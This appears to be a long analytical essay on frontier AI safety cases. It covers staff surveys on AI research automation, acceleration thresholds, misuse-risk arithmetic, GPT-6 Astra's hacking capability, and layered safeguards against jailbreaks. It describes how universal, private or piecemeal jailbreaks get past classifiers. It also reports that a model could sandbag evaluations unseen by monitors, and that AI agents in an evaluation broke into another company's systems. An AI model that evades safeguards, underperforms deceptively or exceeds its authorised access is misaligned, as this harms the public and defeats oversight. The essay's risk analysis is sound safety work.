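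METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, especially the most that a model they had barely used might do with better tools. In earlier trials, it had found that people struggle to estimate AI's effect on their own work. The forum user wunan, in *wunan's shortform*, cited one of those trials as evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Poor calibration makes the staff's productivity figures weak evidence in either direction, but it does not necessarily mean that the staff understated the danger, since overestimating AI's help would make a model look more capable than it is.

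Even a perfect survey would be open to a further objection. Suppose a model could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results, while people only chose what to study. It would not have fully automated research or be able to replace an entry-level researcher who has to set priorities, yet AI progress might still speed up enormously. METR therefore said it was uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. It also wanted an explicit argument for using AI research as the early proxy for other fields.

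METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own evaluations and the absence of credible reports of automation after months of public use. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. A safety case can fail to support its conclusion even when the conclusion is true, so a reviewer who approves it on other evidence should say so, as METR did.

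### A threshold for acceleration

Anthropic relied on its staff again to determine whether AI had helped produce an unexpected jump in the capabilities of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It had interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive, though outside reviewers received more of them.

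By July 2026, Anthropic had a threshold closer to METR's concern. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. This threshold suits expert judgement better than the question "could the model replace a colleague?", because staff can compare their impressions with a measured rate.

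In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had considerably sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. METR later read the private version of the report, which, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic said the factor was not yet two because it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

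Anthropic's public statement fairly described its best guess, but it fails as a rule-out claim because such a claim requires the upper end of the plausible range to be below the threshold. METR reached a similar verdict in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

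On the same day, METR published a broader assessment after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

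METR measured the faster pace from October 2025, four months before the February decision, when Anthropic described progress as fairly steady. Four months is a short time in which to notice a change of pace, and METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the early part of the acceleration. Still, the later measurement shows that Anthropic was right to have little confidence in the steady trend, and that the trend should have carried little weight in a rating of "very low". It does not show that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher.

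Readers outside the company can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Cotra, the reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause are among the redactions, so the public has to take METR's word on the threshold's second condition.

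Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

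That explanation doesn't undermine Anthropic's August assessment of its current models. The policy does take expected progress into account, but it already did so in July. Since the central estimate was just under two and models were still improving, a reviewer in August should have asked how Anthropic expected its next model to change that estimate.

### Checking staff estimates against measured progress

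Staff can report productivity gains much larger than the resulting speed-up in AI progress, and Cotra offers a simple model of why. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, labour productivity must rise by the square of that factor, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

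The match is less impressive than it looks because small changes in the assumptions change the answer a lot. The model still helps interpret the February survey. If compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress, doubling researchers' labour makes algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast and speeds up overall progress by only about 20 per cent. The median answer in February was therefore compatible with a trend that looked steady. The top answer, an eightfold gain, was close to what Cotra's model requires to double the speed of overall progress.

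METR has also tried to build tests that models still fail. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported new evaluations of public models and warned that the relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure. The new tasks include some that are longer and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these. Models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people.

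These failures are evidence of a gap, but they do not restore the inability argument. People have to decide whether an evaluation is useful, so the marking still depends on expert opinion. A model with poor research judgement could also still speed up AI progress if people supplied the judgement and it did everything else. METR itself raised this objection to the February report.

### Making expert judgement more reliable

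The easiest improvement is to give respondents a finer scale. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting respondents enter any percentage. A developer should publish the spread of answers as well as the average. If fifteen people say 1 per cent and one says 50, the average is about 4 per cent and the median is 1, but the sixteenth person's reason for disagreeing is more useful to know than either figure.

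The questions should be neutral, and staff should not be able to tell which answer would let a release go ahead. If the developer wants to check for misunderstandings, it should contact all respondents, or a random selection, and publish their answers from before and after it contacted them. METR also asked for details of how long respondents had used the model and what access they had. In the February survey, some of the respondents' experience was with versions earlier than the final one.

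Surveying more employees reduces only some kinds of error. If 16 randomly chosen employees all agree, up to about 17 per cent of the workforce could still disagree, at 95 per cent confidence. If 100 all agree, that figure falls to about 3 per cent. But all 100 would still work for the company whose model release depends on their answer, and they might share the same blind spots.

Outsiders don't have that conflict of interest, though they may know less. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) is an example of asking them a precise question. Experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent to a threefold acceleration by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. Such numbers can be scored later, whereas an answer of "under 50 per cent" hardly can. They can also be badly wrong. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026)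 notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In the laboratory trial of novices, by contrast, forecasters and virologists had expected too much from AI. METR contributed most by checking the evidence, as when it found the missing survey response and calculated the 1.97.

The developer can check these opinions against indicators chosen in advance. METR suggested tracking the efficiency of algorithms and spending on research inputs, which might reveal a change before staff notice it. The developer also has to choose the method of analysis in advance. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Mowshowitz puts the estimate at about 1.7 before the latest internal models and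 1.9 with them. A company that chose its method after seeing the data could get an estimate above or below two.

Before measuring anything, the developer should write down the baseline period, the index, whether unreleased models count, how far ahead "expect" applies, and what the developer will do if the interval includes the threshold. This would have settled in advance whether a figure of 1.97 counted as crossing the threshold, though it would not have made Anthropic's August estimate more precise.

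## Restating the safety claim and setting the acceptable risk

Once neither tests nor staff opinion can support the claim that a model cannot cause a harm, the developer has to make a weaker claim, usually about how likely the harm is. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers models that could help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It recommends that the developer of such a model make a "strong argument" that individuals and fairly small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using its products or stealing the model's weights.

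An inability argument doesn't need to specify the attackers, because a model that can't help anyone can't help any particular group. Whether the new claim holds depends on who the attackers are, since safeguards that stop an undergraduate may not stop a funded team. Anthropic therefore has a separate threshold for models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. For that threshold, the imagined attacker has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.

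The claim also needs a baseline for "more likely". For novel weapons, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date matters because a baseline of currently available models would rise with every release, including the developer's own. Anthropic gives no number for "significantly", so a developer that wants a testable claim has to supply one.

### Estimating the added risk

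The harm that a model adds through misuse in a year can be written as a product of five factors:

added harm = N × s × b × d × H

N is the number of people who would seriously try to cause the harm, s is the share of them who would use this model, and b is the fraction of those users who get past the safeguards. d is the increase in the chance of success for someone who gets past them, and H is the harm from one success.

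The factor d is a difference between two probabilities, whereas uplift trials often report a ratio. Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 gave a ratio of 2.53. If the same ratio applied to real attacks, and an attacker's chance of success without the model was 10 per cent, the model would add about 15 percentage points. If that chance was one in 10,000, the model would add about 1.5 in 10,000. A measured ratio is therefore of little use for judging risk without an estimate of how often attackers succeed unaided.

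Suppose a model could help someone sabotage a regional power grid in winter. All the numbers are invented. Each year 100 people seriously try, half of them would use the model, and 2 per cent of those get past its safeguards. Getting past them raises a person's chance of success from 1 to 4 per cent, and a successful attack kills 400 people. The model would then add 0.03 successful attacks a year, or one every 33 years, and 12 expected deaths a year. Without safeguards it would add 1.5 attacks and 600 deaths a year.

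The average chance of success across everyone who tries rises only from 1 per cent to 1.03 per cent. The developer could fairly say that attackers had not become significantly more likely to succeed, even though the model would be expected to cause 12 deaths a year. A safety case should therefore give both the change in the chance of success and the expected number of deaths.

Nobody knows much about any of these factors, so the table gives an invented range for each one as well as an invented best guess. The last column shows how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty in the final answer.

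| Factor | Low | Best guess | High | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who would try | 20 | 100 | 500 | 23% |
| Share who would use the model | 25% | 50% | 100% | 4% |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 0.2% | 2% | 20% | 46% |
| Added chance of success | 1 point | 3 points | 9 points | 10% |
| Deaths per success | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 17% |

Each factor's share is the squared logarithm of the ratio of its high value to its low value, divided by the sum of those squares for all five factors. This calculation assumes the errors are independent, as does the combined range of about 0.4 to 360 deaths a year. A perfect uplift trial, which would fix the added chance of success at 3 percentage points, would narrow that range only to between 0.5 and 300. Knowing exactly how often attackers get past the safeguards would narrow it to between 1 and 145.

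With other ranges, another factor could dominate. But there is reason to expect the safeguards to be a large source of uncertainty in practice, because they may fail for many users at once. A universal jailbreak is a way round a model's safeguards that works across most questions in a dangerous field. If someone publishes one, nearly every attacker can get through. A 2 per cent chance each year of this happening gives the same 12 expected deaths as a steady 2 per cent of attackers getting through, but a year in which it does happen has 600 deaths.

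The number of people who would attempt a catastrophic attack is hard to estimate. Such attacks are rare, so there are few past cases to count, and a cheap and capable assistant might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried.

Luca Righetti, whose 2024 essay called for harder capability tests, later made an estimate of this kind for biology at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He started from a specific capability, helping more science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and used past cases and expert judgement to estimate the expected yearly harm. This approach lets critics dispute one factor at a time, but the capability test, the only part a developer can measure in-house, may provide one of the less important inputs.

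The formula leaves out two routes to harm. Someone who steals the weights faces no safeguards, so theft needs its own calculation, with b set to 1 and the result multiplied by the chance of a theft. A model may also cause harm without a malicious user, so the developer has to estimate how often the model runs with access to something important, and how often it would then take a seriously harmful, unauthorised action.

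The developer can work backwards from the risk it will accept to a target for the safeguards. If the developer in the example will accept one added attack in 1,000 years, the safeguards can let through at most one in 1,500 would-be attackers. The developer should choose the acceptable risk before it learns how well the safeguards perform, for the same reason it should set a test threshold before seeing the scores.

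### The bars that developers have set

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, "High" and the more severe "Critical". It rated ChatGPT agent High in biology. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model is Critical in biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

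The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The definitions for biology and cyberattacks refer to additional expected harm at severe scale, which is close to the product in the formula above. The company then judges whether its mitigations have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

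All three companies therefore assess what the model could do without protections separately from whether the protections are good enough. The first question has fairly concrete answers. For the second, each company uses a phrase such as "strong argument", "sufficiently minimize" or "acceptable level", and none gives a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Safety cases in other industries can have a numerical objective, but one would be hard to defend here because the estimate spans three orders of magnitude. Without one, honest reviewers can accept all the evidence and still disagree about whether the case succeeds. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

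### Marginal and absolute risk

A developer can also assess marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing its model adds to the risk from other available models and tools. To assess absolute risk, it would instead assume that every developer has similar models and practices.

The case for the marginal measure is that a decision should depend on its consequences. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model prevents no attacks and deprives everyone else of its benefits. The case for the absolute measure is that every developer can use this argument at the same time to justify releasing a model, each by pointing to the others' models.

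An example shows when that objection applies. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, an attacker tries all five, and each company's safeguards independently let 2 per cent of attackers through. The attacker gets help from at least one model 9.6 per cent of the time. If one company withdrew its model, that would fall to 7.8 per cent, so each company's marginal contribution is 1.8 percentage points, and the five contributions add up to nearly all of the risk. If none of the five models had safeguards, the attacker would always get help and one company's withdrawal would change nothing, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero.

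Marginal risk is a reasonable measure only when most developers have good safeguards. A single unprotected model of equal ability reduces every other company's marginal risk to zero, which is why marginal risk matters so much to the debate over open-weight models.

Anthropic allows marginal arguments but makes them harder to use. In its regular risk reports, the company must analyse the absolute risk for each threat and acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If the company believes the industry-wide risk is high and proceeds partly on marginal grounds, it must compare its capabilities and protections with its competitors', set out the benefits of proceeding, and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate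 body with a part in the company's governance, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

These rules would expose a careless argument about marginal risk, but Anthropic would still have to judge its rivals' safeguards on limited evidence, because it cannot inspect them from the inside.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because of the distinction between the two kinds of risk. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations if other developers do not.

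The gap between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends varies by threat. For known chemical and biological weapons, there is almost no gap. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced with Claude Opus 4, and it expects to meet its own recommendation continuously, but it gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

For novel weapons, there is a wide gap between the recommendation and the company's own plan. The recommendation is an argument that holds even against well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security around the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five levels. The company plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, study the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers, but it does not say that it expects to meet the recommendation. For automated AI research, the company broadly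 expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but makes no promise about how safe the result will be.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found that lists of required controls were too rigid for future models, so it now specifies what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument must cover.

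Critics objected that the rewrite gave up the commitment that had made the policy worth having. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is easy to keep when nobody is competing, but the new policy relaxes it when competition would make it hard to keep. Other developers can cite the same reasoning, so the policy could help sustain the race it was meant to cope with.

The policy contains two conditional promises to delay, both for models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation that most worried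 the company. There, Anthropic says only that it remains free to pause and would strongly consider it.

This gap became more pressing in November, when Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated AI research. A reviewer should now ask which of these situations the company believes it is in, and on what evidence.

### A demonstrated capability

The decisions about Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were precautions against capabilities that nobody had shown the models to have. In September 2026, however, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after concluding that it met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It reached its conclusion by 1 September and released the model two days later.

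A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's strongest evidence came from experiments on real software. Its experts supervised the model for safety but were not allowed to guide its research. According to OpenAI, the model built a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. Experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the released product's protections, and the model took another 12 hours to defeat the official version. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

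Outside testing was less conclusive. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for offensive hacking ability, reports that success on the company's hard challenges rose from 17 per cent with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 39 per cent. But neither model solved any top-tier challenge, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Read literally, the definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, so the published evidence does not quite establish a Critical rating. The evidence does show that the model can find and exploit serious flaws in real products, which rules out any safety argument based on inability.

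In December, the UK government's AI Security Institute published further evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes tests of both models on the institute's hardest simulated company network. Specialists had reviewed the network's security design, nobody had deliberately left a way in, and no human helped the models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

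With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate on this one network is at least 78 per cent. But the conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Alert defenders at a real company might have caught the model.

The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show how often a member of the public could get the same help. In the formula, it helps estimate the added chance of success for someone who has already got past the safeguards. It may also help estimate how many people would try, because the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the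 National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now.

OpenAI had justified the release of GPT-6 Astra in September by pointing to its protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two routes to severe harm, a malicious user and a model that takes harmful action without authorisation. There had recently been an example of the second, when AI agents in one of the company's hacking evaluations broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and initially limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers. OpenAI admitted that the limits would also block some legitimate work by defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

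For misuse, the system card lists three catastrophic scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, OpenAI assessed whether the model reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. This covers much of what a risk estimate requires, but the company published no probabilities or estimate of the remaining risk. Its leadership found the safeguards sufficient based on an internal report, and the public has only a summary of that report. It is therefore much harder for outsiders to check the claim that the safeguards make the model safe than the claim that it is dangerous without them.

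The same system card also keeps an inability argument for the next capability level, Critical. OpenAI argued that GPT-6 Astra had not reached that level in biology because it scored below the thresholds on all four tests now used for it. On one test, which involves predicting how well variants of a virus shell will package, the model scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI called its thresholds preliminary and set those for the three newest tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

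These rule-out tests have the usual weaknesses, and another finding in the card adds to them. When OpenAI instructed the model to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This is not evidence that the model deliberately underperformed on the biology tests, where nobody had told it to. But OpenAI also found the model's written reasoning less revealing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the lack of visible sandbagging supports a low score less than it would have for Sol.

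## Arguing that safeguards are sufficient

A safeguards argument like the one OpenAI made for GPT-6 Astra depends on how hard people try to get past the protections, how soon the developer notices when they succeed, and how long the weakness goes unfixed. Testing the model alone therefore cannot show whether the argument holds.

### What each layer contributes

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, but it is weak protection on its own. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that many widely known universal jailbreaks could bypass the refusals of most models, so an attacker with no other safeguard to get past could have had lasting help from a model of their choice.

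Classifiers are separate AI systems that read the main model's inputs and outputs and stop dangerous exchanges as they happen. A harmful request then has to get past several systems, which helps most if they miss different kinds of harmful requests.

A defender looking for flaws in software and an attacker doing the same may send identical requests, so it is hard to decide which requests a classifier should block. Developers therefore add a safety margin by also blocking requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones. Anthropic widened this margin for Claude Fable 5, the restricted version of its Mythos model that it released in June 2026. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It aims to block everything in the first two categories, and it also blocks a large part of the third so that it misses fewer high-risk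 requests.

A wide margin frustrates legitimate users, so developers have a reason to narrow it later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update that made the biology classifier block far fewer benign requests than it did at launch. Test results from before such a change may not hold after it, so a safety case should record which setting the testers faced. In February, Anthropic said it generally ran a dedicated bounty to test a significant change before deploying it.

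When one of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers triggers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported in June that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. This is the closest a safeguarded model comes to being shown incapable, because testers can measure what the product will do. But benchmark requests are undisguised, so these tests don't show whether the classifiers would also trigger for an attacker who hides the purpose of a request.

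Offline monitoring examines conversations after they have taken place. Because nobody is waiting for an answer, the developer can use slower and more powerful classifiers. This monitoring is too late to block anything in those conversations, but it can reveal that the other layers have failed. It was part of Anthropic's plan when the company introduced stronger protections in May 2025, but by February 2026 Anthropic had de-emphasised it because the results were not actionable enough to make it a priority.

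Anthropic gave no further explanation, but the rarity of real attacks would be enough to cause the problem. Suppose one conversation in a million is dangerous, and the monitor flags 99 per cent of dangerous conversations and one in a thousand harmless ones. Investigators would have to read about a thousand false alarms for each real case. Investigation can still be worthwhile when something narrows the search. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cases of biological misuse.

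Identity checks and account bans slow attackers down, because anyone who triggers the classifiers too often has to get a new account and pass the checks again. Developers also offer outsiders bounties for finding and reporting jailbreaks, and hire investigators to search criminal forums for jailbreaks on sale. These searches improve safety only once the developer fixes the vulnerabilities they find, usually by retraining the classifiers or the model to recognise the new attack.

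### Turning testers' effort into an estimate of risk

A reviewer cannot tell from a list of safeguard layers how much risk is left. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents an argument that addresses this. In its example, a developer has already given up on arguing that the model lacks the dangerous capability, and wants to keep the expected harm from one kind of attack below a threshold. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

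The developer starts by measuring how much the safeguards hinder attackers. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Paid testers try to get the protected model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives. The developer then plots a curve for each tester, relating time spent to requests fulfilled.

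Real bans would repeatedly interrupt the testers and make these curves erratic. The developer therefore tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. A separate team estimates this penalty by trying to get around the identity checks. Combining the curves gives E(r), the total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.

Someone who makes Q requests a week needs r/Q weeks to make r requests to an unprotected model. With the protected model, the same requests take r/Q + E(r) weeks. Clymer and colleagues assume that the person is then equally likely to succeed, so:

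chance of success after r/Q + E(r) weeks with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q weeks without them

The developer averages this chance over how long attackers are willing to persist, then multiplies the average by the number of attempts a year and the harm from each success. To find the added risk, the developer repeats the calculation for a world without the model and subtracts that result from the first.

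In the invented example of the counterfeiting coach, suppose that 40 people a year try to forge banknotes. A novice needs 10 weeks to reach a 20 per cent chance of success with an unprotected model, 25 weeks if they have to get the same answers past the safeguards, and 40 weeks without any model. Half of the novices would persist for 10 weeks, a tenth for 25 and one in fifty for 40. To keep the sums simple, nobody succeeds before the stated time, and further effort does not raise the chance of success.

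An unprotected model then leads to 4 successful forgeries a year, a protected one to 0.8, and no model to 0.16, so the protected model adds 0.64 a year compared with no model. If evading the safeguards took more than 30 weeks, a novice would do better without the model, and the developer would need no further calculation.

The five-factor estimate assumed that safeguards stop a fixed share of attackers. Here, safeguards delay attackers, and they work because some attackers give up. A universal jailbreak removes most of the delay at once. If somebody publishes one, the 15 weeks in the example shrink to almost nothing and forgeries rise back towards 4 a year.

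Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release and correct any dangerous deployment within a month, by withdrawing access if necessary. They simulated a jailbreak that suddenly and completely defeated the safeguards. With their example numbers, the yearly risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers needed time to use the jailbreak, so a one-month response was fast enough. The one-month limit is arbitrary, and the simulation justifies it only for attacks that take a long time.

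The written safety case has three main branches. The developer argues that the model adds serious risk only through the route studied, that the safeguards and the response policy keep this risk below the threshold, and that both will stay in place. Most of the detail is in the second branch, where the developer must show that the requests are representative, that the testers are more capable than the attackers and well paid to succeed, and that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones.

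Only part of this rests on measurement. Experts assess whether the requests are representative, how many attempts there would be, and how long attackers would persist. A reviewer has to question those experts as closely as METR questioned Anthropic's staff survey. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they accept that some of its assumptions are false. One is that the AI model affects risk only by saving time. If novices could never succeed without the AI model, it would still be useful to them even with a 30-week delay.

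They also warn that this kind of case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. They offer no solution for attacks that unfold faster than a developer can respond.

### Anthropic's argument about known biological weapons

Anthropic published a real argument of this type in its February 2026 risk report. It concerned Claude Opus 4.6 and attackers with modest resources who want to make a known biological weapon. The reasoning runs as follows:

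1. Making such a weapon takes months, and a non-expert would need guidance throughout, through dozens of queries over weeks or months.
2. The attacker therefore needs a way round the safeguards that works on most relevant questions and leaves the model's answers accurate and detailed.
3. Jailbreaks that do both are rare, and hardly any become public.
4. When Anthropic learns of one, it repairs the hole.

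From this, Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk was "very low but not negligible", in both marginal and absolute terms.

The evidence for the third step came largely from Anthropic's bounty programme, which had averaged more than 100 active testers a month since May 2025. Testers tried to get answers to eight harmful biology questions, and Anthropic paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and smaller sums for narrower ones. Testers in this programme and elsewhere found jailbreaks, but Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak against the new classifiers that an ordinary internet search would turn up. Its investigators had not found one for sale either, though the company noted that they might just have failed to get into the right forums.

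Anthropic can also train its safeguards on the testers' attempts. This improves the safeguards, but if the same testers later fail to break them, that is weaker evidence that attackers who work differently would also fail. To avoid this problem, the developer that Clymer and colleagues describe uses testers' findings only for ordinary repairs that it would also make after release.

On the fourth step, Anthropic had fixed every jailbreak it knew of except the most recent, which it was still working on. The fixes had taken longer than it had hoped, and it did not publish how long they took, so a reviewer cannot compare those times with a limit such as the one-month deadline.

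In 2025 Anthropic had argued that if public jailbreaks became much more common than expected, it would very likely notice and could then take costly measures. A bounty and a search of criminal forums may well reveal a jailbreak that people are sharing, but they are less likely to reveal one that a single attacker keeps private. Anthropic had also de-emphasised the monitoring that might catch a private jailbreak in use.

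Anthropic was also reassured by limited tests in which most jailbreaks seemed to make the model less capable. Three months later, its own researchers found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1 per cent for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. They advised developers not to rely on this loss of capability in a safety case.

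### The other ways in

Anthropic's report describes eight threat variants. In the first, which Anthropic considered the most likely, an attacker uses a published universal jailbreak. In the second, the attacker discovers a jailbreak alone. Anthropic responds that even extensive testing finds only a limited number of jailbreaks, and that many of them exploit overlapping weaknesses, so one fix may block several of them.

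The third variant is a private purchase. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the seller would have to find buyers who keep quiet instead of claiming the bounty, and the attacker would risk detection by buying. The prices partly support this. A novice with less than $30,000 cannot match a $45,000 bounty. A seller could earn more than the bounty by charging ten buyers $5,000 each, but each extra buyer might report the jailbreak. The reasoning is weaker for a rich buyer, who can outbid the bounty and demand exclusivity.

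The fourth, fifth and sixth variants avoid the safeguards altogether, through exemptions Anthropic grants to trusted users or through theft of the model's weights. Anthropic redacted the seventh, so outsiders cannot judge whether the list covers the main dangers.

In the last variant, the attacker asks only innocent-looking questions and pieces the dangerous answer together from the replies. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it designed the classifiers to limit such tactics, but it published no test of how well they do so. The safety margin matters most for this variant because the margin covers requests that look harmless, so a developer that narrows it should retest this variant first.

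Two later developments changed what the argument must cover. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such attackers can pay for their own search for a jailbreak, which makes the second and third variants more likely. In an August report, the company rated the risk from known biological weapons "low" instead of "very low". The same report disclosed that a large amount of contractor traffic had run without the biology filters, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes.

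### If a single session is enough

Nearly all of the February argument depends on its first step. If an attacker needs months of help, the developer has time to find and fix a jailbreak before the attacker gains much from it, but if one long session is enough, even a brief gap in the safeguards matters.

Anthropic offered no experimental evidence for this step. It expected sustained help to be far more useful, but said it could not confidently rule out a non-expert getting a detailed plan in one session and carrying it out alone. Its planning trial gives some reason to doubt the step, because participants who had Claude Opus 4 for at most two days wrote much better plans than those without it. But every plan still contained a critical failure, which supports Anthropic's view that an attacker would have to return for more help.

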